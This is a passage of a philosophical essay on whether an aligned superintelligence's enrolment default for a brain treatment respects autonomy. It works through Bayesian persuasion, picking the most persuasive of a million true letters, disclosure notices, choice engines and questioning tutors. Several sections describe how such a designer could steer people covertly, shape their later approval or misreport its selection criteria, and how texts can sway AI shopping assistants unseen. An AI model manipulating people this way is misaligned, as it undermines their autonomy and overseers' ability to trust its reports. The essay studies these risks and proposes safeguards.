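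People gain nothing from this rule. Without any message, all 100 decline, and 70 of them are right. Under the rule, 30 suited people rightly accept and 40 unsuited people rightly decline, so 70 are right again. Only the designer gains, because acceptances rise from 0 to 60. If it had shared the test results, all 100 people would have been right. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern for a firm that decides how much customers can learn from a trial of its product. The firm's best trial convinces some customers that the product isn't for them and leaves the others just keen enough to buy.

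The scheme works only if the designer is bound by its rule. If it could change the rule after seeing the test results, it would recommend the treatment to everyone and people would stop listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real arrangements that bind senders, such as the registration of clinical trials before they start and the American prosecutor's duty to hand over evidence that favours the accused. The scheme therefore works partly because the rule is public. This poses a difficulty for Kant's affirmative principle, even if we narrow it to plans that succeed only because people understand and trust them. The three-in-seven rule is such a plan, yet it leaves people no better off than if the designer had said nothing.

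### What would protect the receiver

The result depends on what the designer wants. A designer that cares only about people deciding correctly would share every test result, because that makes 100 people right instead of 70.

A designer can have reason to reveal everything even if it doesn't fully share people's aims. Suppose it scores one point for each correct decision and a bonus for each acceptance. Getting an unsuited person to accept loses it a point and earns it the bonus, so it gains only if the bonus is worth more than a point. With a smaller bonus the designer reveals everything, and with a larger one it switches to the three-in-seven rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who makes a similar switch. He pays for a fully revealing study if the policy he wants follows the public interest closely enough, and otherwise pays for no study. But they also show that bringing two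 parties' aims closer together sometimes leads the sender to reveal less, because it then takes less information to sway the receiver.

The enrolment example assumes an aligned designer, but even an aligned designer may judge whom the treatment suits by standards other than the person's own. Suppose the treatment would sharpen a man's memory but make him bored with his oldest friends, and he would rather keep the friends. By his standards, it doesn't suit him. A designer that sincerely aims at his good but ranks memory higher than he does has a reason to use the three-in-seven rule on people like him.

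Outside information can improve people's decisions even when it doesn't change their minds, because it changes what the designer recommends. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the judge would gain from learning even a little more after hearing the prosecutor. Suppose everyone can get a free second opinion that is right 60% of the time. The designer's best response is to recommend the treatment to only 20 of the 70 unsuited people. A recommendation then means a 60% chance that the treatment is suitable, which is just enough for people to accept it despite a discouraging second opinion. Fifty people accept, and the number who decide correctly rises from 70 to 80. This assumes that the designer knows how accurate the second opinion is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender that doesn't know what its receivers learn elsewhere and has to work it out as it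 goes.

People could also demand better odds. If everyone refused any recommendation that meant less than a 75% chance that the treatment suited them, the designer could recommend it to only one in seven unsuited people. Forty people would accept it and 90 would make the right choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can fully commit to refusing whenever any doubt remains can force full disclosure. Individuals would find such commitments hard to keep, since someone whose recommendation means a 60% chance does better by accepting it. A parliament could perhaps enforce a threshold for them by barring the health service from recommending the treatment when the odds are too low.

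### Nudges as signals

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) apply this model to nudging. The choice architect is the sender, and the nudge is the rule that determines what people see. The nudge changes what they believe, and therefore what they choose, without changing their options or the consequences.

This fits some nudges much better than others. A default that people read as a recommendation is a signal in this sense. But the man who never opened his notice hasn't updated any beliefs, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's rational receiver wouldn't stay enrolled out of inertia. Frey and Ethayarajh themselves describe nudges as exploiting the limits of human cognition. They account for those limits by asking how much information a particular kind of reader can extract from a text.

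They use the idea to study texts that influence AI agents without looking any different to humans. In more than six million product listings on the craft marketplace Etsy, the information that an AI model could use to predict an AI shopping assistant's choices rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible rise. A study with human readers found little or no change in what they learned from the listings. The data are observational, and sellers may simply have copied whatever sold well. Still, this is a problem for anyone who plans to have her own AI system vet the enrolment letter, because a designer could write a letter that reads normally to her but sways her assistant.

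Language models can already try this kind of open persuasion. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), one set of instructions tells the model to explain its Bayesian calculation to the person it is persuading.

### The best of a million honest letters

A perfectly rational reader would draw the same conclusion from any two letters with the same content, and would assume the worst if a letter left out an obvious fact. Real readers don't reliably do either, so a designer can also steer them by choosing which true wording to use.

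Suppose the health service could send many different true letters. Compared with the average letter, some raise enrolment and some lower it, and these effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the letters are then within 2 points of the average. The designer considers N letters, predicts the effect of each, and sends everyone the one with the highest prediction. If its predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects, its average gain in percentage points is

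gain = r × 2 × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula includes r because imperfect predictions exaggerate. A letter that looks four standard deviations better than average will, on average, turn out to be only 4r standard deviations better.

E(N) is approximately (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*), which is about 1.54 for ten letters and 4.87 for a million. A human team that compares ten letters and predicts poorly (r = 0.3) therefore gains 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points. A designer that compares a million letters and predicts very well (r = 0.9) gains 0.9 × 2 × 4.87, or about 8.8 points.

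| Letters compared | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 points | 8.8 points |

Searching through more letters roughly triples the gain, as does predicting better, and doing both raises it more than ninefold. In a country of 50 million adults, a gain of 0.9 points is about 460,000 people and a gain of 8.8 points is about 4.4 million, all of whom got a true letter.

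The bottom right figure is the least certain. It depends on effects following a normal distribution even at nearly five standard deviations above average, where the best of a million letters would fall. There may be no true letter that good. The formula also requires the letters to be independent, but a million drafts with only tiny differences between many of them may amount to a thousand distinct ones, which would cut the gain to 5.8 points. Predictions may also be worse for unusual letters, which are the ones a search turns up. On the other hand, the formula is for a single letter sent to everybody. If a letter that works on one reader puts off another, a designer could gain more by choosing a letter for each reader.

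The assumed spread of 2 points is plausible. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that the wording of the treatment explained 0.2% of the variation in people's behavior in vaccination trials. If 80% of people stay enrolled, 0.2% of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The comparison is rough because the trials tested different interventions, such as a payment, rather than rewordings of one letter.

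The same research suggests that r = 0.9 is some way off. Three of the four AI models hugely overestimated how much wording mattered, since it explained 61% to 72% of the variation in their predictions. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), language models misjudged the effects of messages about climate change by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, twice the error of simple statistical models. Newer models forecast better, but even GPT-6 Astra's typical error of nearly three points is larger than the typical difference between letters here, so we don't know what r today's best models would achieve.

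### Notices about notices

The health service could disclose how it picked the letter by adding, "We compared a million versions of this letter and sent the one that people are least likely to refuse." But it could word this disclosure in many other truthful ways. For example, "We compared a million drafts before writing to you" makes the process sound diligent. If the designer picks whichever disclosure leads to the fewest opt-outs, it should disclose that choice too, and would again have to choose how to word it.

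The designer's influence can be limited even if this regress never ends. If each further notice could move enrolment half as much as the one before, the total gain from 8.8 + 4.4 + 2.2 and so on would never exceed 17.6 points, and readers would give up long before that. But the designer always chooses the wording of the last notice, and the reader doesn't learn how. Adding another notice can't fix this, because the designer words that one too, so the regress stops only at a step where the designer has no choice to make.

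One way to arrange that is a fixed template, where a panel could write the letter and leave blanks for the facts. The designer then has only one letter to choose from, and because E(1) is zero, it gains nothing however well it predicts. Somebody still has to choose the template, but they do it once and in public, and other people can compare it with the alternatives. The advantage disappears if the panel asks the superintelligence for a draft. The blanks also need rules, or the designer will fill in "benefits" with whichever trial result looks best.

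Users can sometimes impose a fixed format themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied chatbots whose operators had told them to favour sponsored products. The most effective short user prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. Tables work well for flights, where everybody knows that price should be a column. It's less obvious which columns a table about a permanent brain treatment should have, and whoever picks them has a lot of influence.

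The alternative is to choose at random among true wordings. The expected gain over the average letter on the list is then zero, whatever N and r are. But a designer that writes its own list could fill it with the 20 letters it rates highest out of a million, pick one at random, and still gain about 7.8 points, compared with 8.8 from using its top-rated letter. The list would therefore have to come from several sources, including people who oppose the treatment. Comparing enrolment across the randomly chosen letters would also show how much the wording matters.

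Templates and lotteries both lose some clarity, since the best explanation for one reader may confuse another. They also require someone to check that the designer sent what the procedure produced.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change how the persuader behaves. The best evidence comes from research on conflicts of interest, where an adviser profits if you follow the advice. Doctors, brokers and auditors often have to disclose such conflicts, on the theory that clients will then be more skeptical of the advice.

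*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005; details in Cain's dissertation of the same title) tested the effect of disclosure with jars of coins. Some of the 147 students guessed how much money was in each jar after seeing it from a distance for ten seconds. Others, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested $20.16 if their partner didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if their partner did.

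The guessers became more sceptical. The gap between the advice and their guesses widened by about $2.50, though that could be due to chance. But the advice had gone up by $4, so their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The coin study was flawed because students generally underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. A later experiment used house prices, which people judged more accurately. For houses that had sold for $175,000 to $200,000, advisers suggested about $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that advisees again earned less when the conflict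 was disclosed.

Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice when clients can punish advisers or learn from feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own result, but the point seems right, and it applies more strongly to the enrolment letters, because a true letter contains no lie to catch. In *The paradox of disclosure*, a review of this research, Sah (2023) concludes that disclosure improves advice where professional norms put clients first and worsens it where self-interest is the norm.

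Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, had people choose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser with a hidden stake in the worse lottery recommended it, 52% of people complied. When the adviser disclosed the stake, people trusted him less, but 81% complied. They didn't want to accuse him of bias or deny him his reward. In a similar experiment, compliance was 84% when the adviser made the disclosure and 52% when it came from a third party. In another, compliance fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their decision after the adviser had left.

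These effects don't always appear outside the laboratory. In a trial of about 1,900 patients, which Sah also describes, the Cleveland Clinic sent some of them a letter before their appointment about their doctor's financial ties to industry. Most of the patients who got the letter knew about the ties afterwards, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and kept their appointments just as often.

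An aligned superintelligence has no financial stake in enrolment, and it may not feel guilt that a warning could relieve. But any designer trying to maximize enrolment will allow for the reader's scepticism by sending the letter that works best on people who have read the warning. That letter may differ from the one that works best on people who haven't.

The social pressure could carry over too. A woman who declines has to tell the system that recommended the treatment and will keep running her health care, while the people in the lottery experiment could refuse in private. She may find it easier to refuse a machine than a doctor, but none of these experiments tested that. The health service could reduce the pressure by having an independent office send the notices and collect the refusals, and by letting people change their answer later without giving a reason.

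## Whether knowing about an influence makes a choice one's own

Suppose the health service adopted most of these safeguards. Everyone gets the same letter, an independent office collects the refusals, and a woman reads the whole notice, thinks about it for a month and stays enrolled. She knows that defaults make people more likely to stay, but this one may have had that effect on her anyway. Whether the choice is still her own depends on what autonomy requires, and the notice does much more to make it hers under some theories than under others.

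### Endorsing what moves you

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts who are equally unable to resist their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wishes he could resist it, while the willing addict is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own, even though he couldn't have done anything else.

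If Frankfurt is right, a nudge doesn't have to be resistible to leave someone's choice intact. The person only has to be content to be moved in that way. He can't be content with something he doesn't know about, so a notice helps a great deal. Suppose a man learns from it that many people stay enrolled because they put off replying, and he recognizes himself. If he thinks "good, I would have dithered for years", he has endorsed the default's effect on him. If the effect annoys him, he can opt out with a one-sentence reply.

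But the designer might have caused the endorsement too. Gerald Dworkin, who set out a similar theory in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), therefore also required what he called procedural independence, which means that a person's reflection on her desires must itself be free of influences that subvert it, such as hypnosis or subliminal suggestion. A notice written by the designer of the default can't guarantee this. The woman may approve of the default because she has weighed it up, or because the letter's warm opening paragraph put her in an approving mood. Further reflection won't settle which, because the same doubt applies to it.

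Her position is even weaker when she can't evaluate the reasons for the treatment. She can't endorse the forty-year forecast, but she can endorse being the sort of person who follows good advice from something that knows more than she does. This is a real commitment, which people often make with doctors. But she has endorsed deferring to the system while knowing very little about what she is deferring to.

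Bovens suggests a check that relies less on what people say about themselves. A nudged choice reflects a genuine preference if it fits with the person's other values and would persist without the nudge. He uses the fable of the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. If the fox starts eating grapes again once someone lowers the vine, his preferences had not changed very deeply. An employer could run a similar test by ending a pension default and seeing who keeps saving. Nobody can remove the influence this way after a permanent change to the brain, so the check would have to come before the treatment.

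### Looking back at how a desire arose

John Christman thought that theories like Frankfurt's pay too little attention to how a person's desires developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be uninhibited and free of self-deception. In later work he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire, or want to disown it, once she reflected on how it came about.

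Christman's test is hypothetical, so a desire can pass it without any disclosure, but disclosure lets people apply the test themselves. Most people who learned that they kept a default partly because declining was one more chore could probably accept it. The widower was sent the letter mentioning his wife's dementia because it would make him feel unable to decline. If he learned this, he would probably want nothing more to do with the scheme. The test separates these cases well, which the weak reading of the publicity condition failed to do.

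Judging a choice by how the person reacts to its history works less well when the true history is too complicated to reflect on. If a woman's wish to stay came from hundreds of features of a letter acting together, she can only react to a summary of that history, and somebody has to write it. A designer that can predict her reaction could also restrict itself to methods she wouldn't mind. That isn't wrong in itself, since a tactful friend does the same. But the designer could get an equally calm reaction by using a method she would hate and describing it soothingly, and she couldn't tell which it had done.

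Defenders of nudging have a good reply to all these worries. As Schmidt and Engelen point out, removing a nudge often leaves people no more in charge of their choices than before. If the health service switched to opting in, many people would go untreated only because they put off signing up. It's hard to see why that would be more autonomous than staying in without thinking about it.

I think this reply refutes the claim that defaults destroy autonomy people would otherwise have had, but it doesn't show that the resulting choice is autonomous. It also ignores that, under the default, these people's thoughtlessness serves someone else's plan.

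### Whether a default can be a reason

Other theories focus less on a person's attitude to her desires than on whether she acts for reasons. Bovens thinks people who are nudged tend not to. His example is a buyer who adds an expensive radio to a new car but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, people typically try to correct themselves, which Bovens takes as a sign that they were following a rule they don't accept. The timing of the purchase caused the choice but doesn't make the radio worth having, just as being first in the cafeteria line doesn't make a dish worth eating.

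Neil Levy rejects this picture in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), where he argues that nudging is a way of giving reasons. When an employer makes a pension plan the default, it implicitly recommends the plan, and a recommendation from someone who knows more than you is a good reason to choose it. People may act on the recommendation quickly and without putting it into words, but they respond to many good reasons that way. Schmidt and Engelen describe a related view on which a mental shortcut is rational if it suits the environment where people use it. On this view, keeping defaults is sensible if well-informed people with good intentions usually set them.

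The man who never opened his notice hasn't taken a hint, so Levy's argument doesn't cover him.

On Levy's account, disclosure is useful because it helps people judge how good a reason a nudge gives them. A default set by a careful health service is better evidence than one set by a company that profits from enrolment, so people need to know who set it and why. An aligned superintelligence looks like a better source still. If it knows far more than any doctor, its recommendation is about the best reason anyone could have to take a treatment.

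But the person also has to be sensitive to whether the reason is a good one. Suppose the health service offers an excellent treatment in one place and a useless one in another. If 80% of people stay enrolled in the excellent treatment and 30% in the useless one, their choices are responding to some difference between the treatments. If the designer's letters can keep 80% enrolled in either, people's choices aren't responding to the merits, however sincerely they list their reasons. An aligned designer would never send the letter for the useless treatment, so people would still end up with the treatment they have good reason to take, but the designer would have responded to those reasons on their behalf.

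### Manipulation in the open

People often assume that disclosure protects against manipulation, and on one influential definition it does so automatically. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulating someone as covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. If she knows what the other person is doing, she can take it into account, so he may be pressuring or annoying her but he isn't manipulating her. Hansen's claim that a fully transparent nudge can't be manipulative makes sense on a definition like this.

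A notice helps only with the influences it reveals. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. By that standard, the enrolment default is visible, but the effect of any tuning in the letters is hidden even from readers who know about the tuning.

Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. If a man tells his sister in front of the whole family, "After all I've done for you, you can't even come for Christmas," she and everyone else can see what he is doing. It may work anyway, and most of us would call it manipulative.

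Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) covers such cases. Beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong, as when a belief is false or guilt is out of proportion to the offence. Noggle held that someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards he himself thinks they should meet. The brother manipulates his sister if he knows she has done nothing to deserve that much guilt. In a later article on nudges, Noggle applied the idea to attention, arguing that it is manipulative to make something more salient than its importance warrants.

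Suppose the health service opens the enrolment letter with the gains in memory and waits until the third page to mention that some patients grow bored with their oldest friends, because this order keeps the most people enrolled. It could disclose that reason, and a careful reader might then turn to page three first. But if her friends matter as much to her as her memory, the layout still misrepresents what is at stake, and on Noggle's view a disclosure at the bottom doesn't excuse it.

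Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) locates the fault in how the influencer chooses a method. Klenk thinks manipulators want to get someone to do something and don't care whether their method shows the person any reasons for doing it. A designer that sends whichever letter produces the fewest refusals is careless in this sense, even if the letter is true, the reader benefits, and the designer publicly announces its procedure. If it instead chose the letter that best helped readers understand the treatment, it would not be manipulative, even if enrolment rose just as much.

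Klenk's definition seems the most useful when the designer is far smarter than the people it influences, because it leads us to ask what the designer selected the letters for. People could understand the answer without understanding any of the psychology. They would still need some way to confirm it, since the designer could select letters that produce refusals and report that it had selected them for clarity.

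### Being glad afterwards

We might ask people later whether they are happy with what happened, instead of settling what autonomy is. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains this standard using imaginary people. Edna, a professor, has long thought she should join her university's pension plan but has never got around to it. When the university enrols her automatically, she is very glad, because the nudge has helped her do what she already wanted.

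Mary is a harder case. Her employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that one just as much. She had no preference beforehand, so the default created one. Sunstein concedes that the employer can't use her approval to choose between the plans, and that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means somebody has to work out which plan is better for her.

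In the enrolment example, it matters a great deal how many of the four in ten are like Edna rather than Mary. Surveying them after the treatment won't reveal this, because both kinds would be grateful. The health service would have to ask people what they wanted before it sent out the letters.

Sunstein still thinks people's approval has some value, because requiring it rules out nudges they end up disliking. This works when the designer is a cafeteria manager, who can't make customers enjoy a bad salad. But Sunstein also worries that a designer could meet the standard by changing what people want, as when the broken hero of Orwell's *1984* comes to love Big Brother. A superintelligence could meet it without breaking anyone, by predicting which enrolment scheme people would rate best a year later and choosing the timing and wording of the survey. Their approval would then be weak evidence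 of good treatment, as surviving publicity was weak evidence of a just plan.

An enhancement raises a further problem, since it may change the person who does the judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned without having it and changes their core preferences. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the audience to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they say it's amazing. But they are vampires now, so it's unclear how much their enthusiasm should count for someone who is still human.

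Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept in *As Judged by Themselves* that people might be happy either way after a life-changing decision, so their own judgment doesn't settle what a policymaker should do. A treatment might transform people in this sense if it changed how they think and what bores them, but not if it only helped them remember where they left their keys.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to repair the test. He imagines a government that nudges a man who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The man comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but his later approval hardly makes the nudge legitimate. Considering his preferences both before and after doesn't always solve the problem either. Someone might want to be a parent, adopt, and still prefer parenthood to a child-free life afterwards, yet value his whole life much less than he used to.

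Pettigrew's solution is to count the values a person has at different times, weighting each of them. He gives the man these numbers:

| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

If the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self, life as a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. A child-free life scores 12, because he would value it at 12 throughout. Pettigrew concludes that this nudge would be legitimate after all, provided the man also favours it afterwards by the same kind of weighing.

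On these numbers, the man would have to give his present self more than 29 times the weight of his future self before the nudge failed the test. The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the 128. This should worry anyone thinking about the enhancement, because a designer that could make people love their new lives intensely enough could get almost any change past this test. Pettigrew does allow people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but a man who has only become very enthusiastic about his own memory doesn't have abhorrent values.

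Pettigrew also suggests, more helpfully, that we ask people whether they are glad someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of their choice. A treated woman might love her new memory and still resent how she got it. Asking her wouldn't stop a designer from shaping her answer, but it would at least let her object to the method.

Later approval may count for more if the treatment really improves reasoning, because the people who have had it may be better judges of the scheme than they were before. Some might even be able to follow parts of the forecast. To check, the health service could have independent scientists plant mistakes in several unrelated proposals and see whether treated people catch more of them. If they do, but never find fault with anything from the designer of their treatment, I would be suspicious of their gratitude.

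### Choice engines

The dispute over autonomy has recently moved to AI systems that help people choose. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends "Choice Engines", which the law might authorize or even require. They would make up for people's missing information and predictable mistakes, and adapt to what each person cares about. He thinks they could make people much better off while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity, because everyone would remain largely free to choose something else. He also warns that ignorant or self-interested operators could use them to deceive and manipulate, and he wants legal safeguards.

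Brendan McCord replied in *Brave New Nudge*, published by the Cosmos Institute, an organization he founded for technologists interested in human flourishing. He is less worried about engines that fail or deceive than about ones that work. As he reads Sunstein, the case for freedom of choice rests on John Stuart Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best, so it weakens once an AI system knows those circumstances better than they do. McCord says Mill also argued that judgment, like a muscle, gets stronger only with use. A woman who accepts an engine's advice about a car may get a better one than she would have picked herself, but she hasn't practised weighing anything up. McCord accepts that this is trivial if she does it once. If she does it for every important decision over ten years, she will still be free to opt out, but may no longer be able to judge when she should.

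His objection therefore has little force against a single default for a single treatment, but much more against a superintelligence that runs the health service, the pension system and the schools in the same way. Bovens raised a milder version of the worry in 2008, when he warned that repeated nudging might "infantilise" people. He added that whether it does is an empirical question, and a hard one to study.

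McCord cites three studies from 2025 as early evidence, but they support him less than he suggests. The most relevant is an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than a control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam without the chatbot. McCord reports this correctly, but he leaves out the students whose chatbot gave hints that teachers helped design. They did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group on the exam. The harm seems to come from a chatbot that gives students answers, so a better design might avoid it.

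In the next study, by Joel Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. McCord writes that they believed they were 24% faster, but that was their forecast beforehand. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. They misjudged their speed both times, but that doesn't show they had lost any skill. The tools were also from early 2025 and are far out of date. The last study, by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done with its help, but it didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show a decline.

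None of these studies looked at people deciding what they want from life, the ability McCord cares about most. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives a more fitting example, but no measurements. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary and had little need to plan. This arrangement was fine until the pension system changed, but Koralus thinks it probably left people less able to adapt. Mill may well be right about judgment, but we don't yet have good evidence of how much of it people lose, or how quickly, when a capable adviser chooses for them.

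### Sunstein's best answer

Sunstein (2014) gave a good reply to this sort of criticism in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, twelve years before McCord made it. He points out that many people would rather not choose. They may be busy, find the subject confusing or painful, or expect to make mistakes. If we override that wish for their own good, we are doing what critics of nudging say they oppose. A woman who has thought about her own limits and handed a decision to someone she trusts has exercised judgment.

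He proposes "simplified active choosing", in which an institution asks people whether they want to decide for themselves or accept the default. The enrolment letter could include the question, "Would you like to make this decision yourself, or should we make it for you?" A person who can't follow the forecast can still answer that, and her answer would give the system a kind of permission that the man with the unopened notice never gave.

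The proposal makes the difficulty easier to handle but doesn't remove it. Sunstein himself says that some default is ultimately necessary for people who never reply. The designer can also influence how people answer the new question, just as it could with the old one. And a person's decision to delegate is only as good as her reasons for trusting the delegate.

Sunstein also concedes part of the point about practice in his longer article on the subject, *Choosing Not to Choose*, where he allows that the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences may count in favour of making people choose. This matters a lot for everyday decisions about food or money, where people get many chances to improve. It matters less for permanent brain treatments, because people don't get repeated practice at choosing them.

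Another of McCord's objections is harder to answer. He says choice engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias, and McCord thinks it will be the engine. Suppose a widow hesitates over the treatment because she is glad that some memories are fading. An engine could treat this as an irrational attachment to the way things are and help her overcome it, or as something she values and help her protect it, and either would feel to her like help.

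Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. The comparison fits Edna's case but not the widow's, because her destination is what is in question. Pettigrew shows that the same problem arises even with pensions. A man pays £140 a month into his pension, and a nudge would get him to pay £200. Whether an ideally rational version of him would agree to this depends on how much it is rational to care about one's distant future, which experts disagree about. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by people's own "purified" preferences, while behavioural economists find that people have no stable ranking of options to purify.

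McCord adds that the process reinforces itself. A woman's preferences come partly from her earlier choices, so if an engine helped with those, she will be easier for it to predict and its advice will appeal to her more. Suppose, for illustration, that each piece of advice she takes closes a tenth of the remaining gap between her standards and the engine's. About a third of the gap is left after ten such decisions, and about 4% after thirty.

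However, people's standards also converge when one learns from the other. A music student's taste moves towards her teacher's, and we don't usually say she has lost herself. A more telling test would be whether influence runs both ways. If the widow explains why she wants to forget and the engine then changes its idea of what is good for her, her standards still have some influence. If it gives the same advice whatever she says, or only presents it more gently, McCord is right that the engine is in charge.

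### Asking questions instead

Koralus wants AI systems that help people inquire, as a good philosophy tutor does. He thinks a question can change your mind and still leave the new view your own, no matter who asked it. For example, most people accept that knowledge is justified true belief. Then someone asks whether you know it's noon if you looked at a stopped watch that happened to show twelve. Many people then give up the definition without anyone having to talk them into it.

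In Koralus's theory, we aim for judgments that would hold up if someone raised the relevant questions. He describes hurriedly ordering fish and vegetables from a delivery app, a meal he would also have chosen after careful thought. If the app displays a large banner about today's most popular dish, he may order that dish instead for fear of missing out. He wouldn't stand by that reason on reflection, so the banner has interfered with his judgment even though every dish is still on the menu.

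A system like this wouldn't enrol the woman by default. It would ask what she would do with a better memory, what she might miss about the way she is now, and how she would feel if the treatment changed her friendships. She might accept or decline, but she would have considered what matters to her. The Turkish experiment offers some support, since the chatbot that gave hints avoided the damage that the one giving answers caused.

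Questions can steer too, as Koralus admits. A tutor's opinion guides which questions he asks, and he will at least raise those he thinks his view answers best. Koralus doesn't mind, because the student may answer them differently. That's reassuring with a human tutor. But suppose there are 20 fair questions about the treatment and the woman has the patience for five. The system can choose among 15,504 sets of five, or about 1.9 million if the order matters. A designer that could predict where each sequence would lead her would have as much room to steer her as it had with a million honest letters.

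Koralus answers that a system must itself seek the truth, and that users should own and control their systems, choose among competing ones, and draw the questions from communities they want to join. This is better than relying on the designer's goodwill. A woman could get one set of questions from a patients' group and another from people who refused the treatment. Researchers could test how much the questions steer people by randomly assigning them to a tutor that favours or opposes the treatment, with both tutors limited to fair questions. If the two groups reached the same decisions, that would strongly support Koralus's view.

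But questions can't give people access to reasons beyond their understanding. The woman can work out how much she cares about her friendships, but no tutor can teach her to judge a forecast that no human scientist can check. She would still be relying on the system for that part of the decision.

### Better rules instead of a helper

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, considered what it would be like to live beside a far smarter helper. He starts with legal precedent. If judges instead tried to reach the best possible result in every case, people would find it harder to predict the law and plan around it. Yudkowsky thinks something similar applies to a benevolent superintelligence. It may be better for it to give people a world with improved rules, which they can understand and use to shape their own futures, than to step in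 whenever it could make things go better. He treats people's reluctance to have something else control their futures as part of what they value, so a designer that aimed at their good would have to take it into account.

Yudkowsky would have the superintelligence steer the woman less. Disclosure doesn't address this, since she can learn from a notice everything about how it steered her and still be steered just as much.

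A superintelligence that wrote general rules would still be steering people, because it could foresee each rule's effects, much as Carolyn foresees the effects of a cafeteria layout. But a rule would give it far less room to tailor its influence to each person. Picking one of a million letters separately for each of 50 million adults is equivalent to making about a billion yes-or-no decisions, while setting a general rule with ten yes-or-no features takes ten. Even ten features allow 1,024 versions, and on the earlier assumptions the best of a thousand letters could raise enrolment by 5.8 points, or 2.9 million people. Everyone would live under the same version, though, and they could read it, argue about it and plan around it.

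For the enhancement, the rule might be that any adult can have the treatment within a week of asking for it. People would keep control of the decision, but those who would have taken the treatment only by default would go without it, as they would under the strong reading of the publicity condition.

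## How a person can judge a design they cannot evaluate

Even people who understand every rule of a scheme may have no idea whether the treatment is any good, because the case for it rests on a forecast that no human scientist can check. A defender might reply that most of us already have surgery without knowing much anatomy and drive over bridges without seeing the engineer's calculations. On this view, if it's sensible to rely on a doctor, it should be even more sensible to rely on something that knows far more than any doctor.

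Nobody can check everything, and people who refused to rely on experts would live shorter lives. But patients with no medical training can still find out whether a surgeon has a licence and how her previous patients have done. It's less clear that people could learn anything equally useful about a superintelligence.

### Being told and understanding

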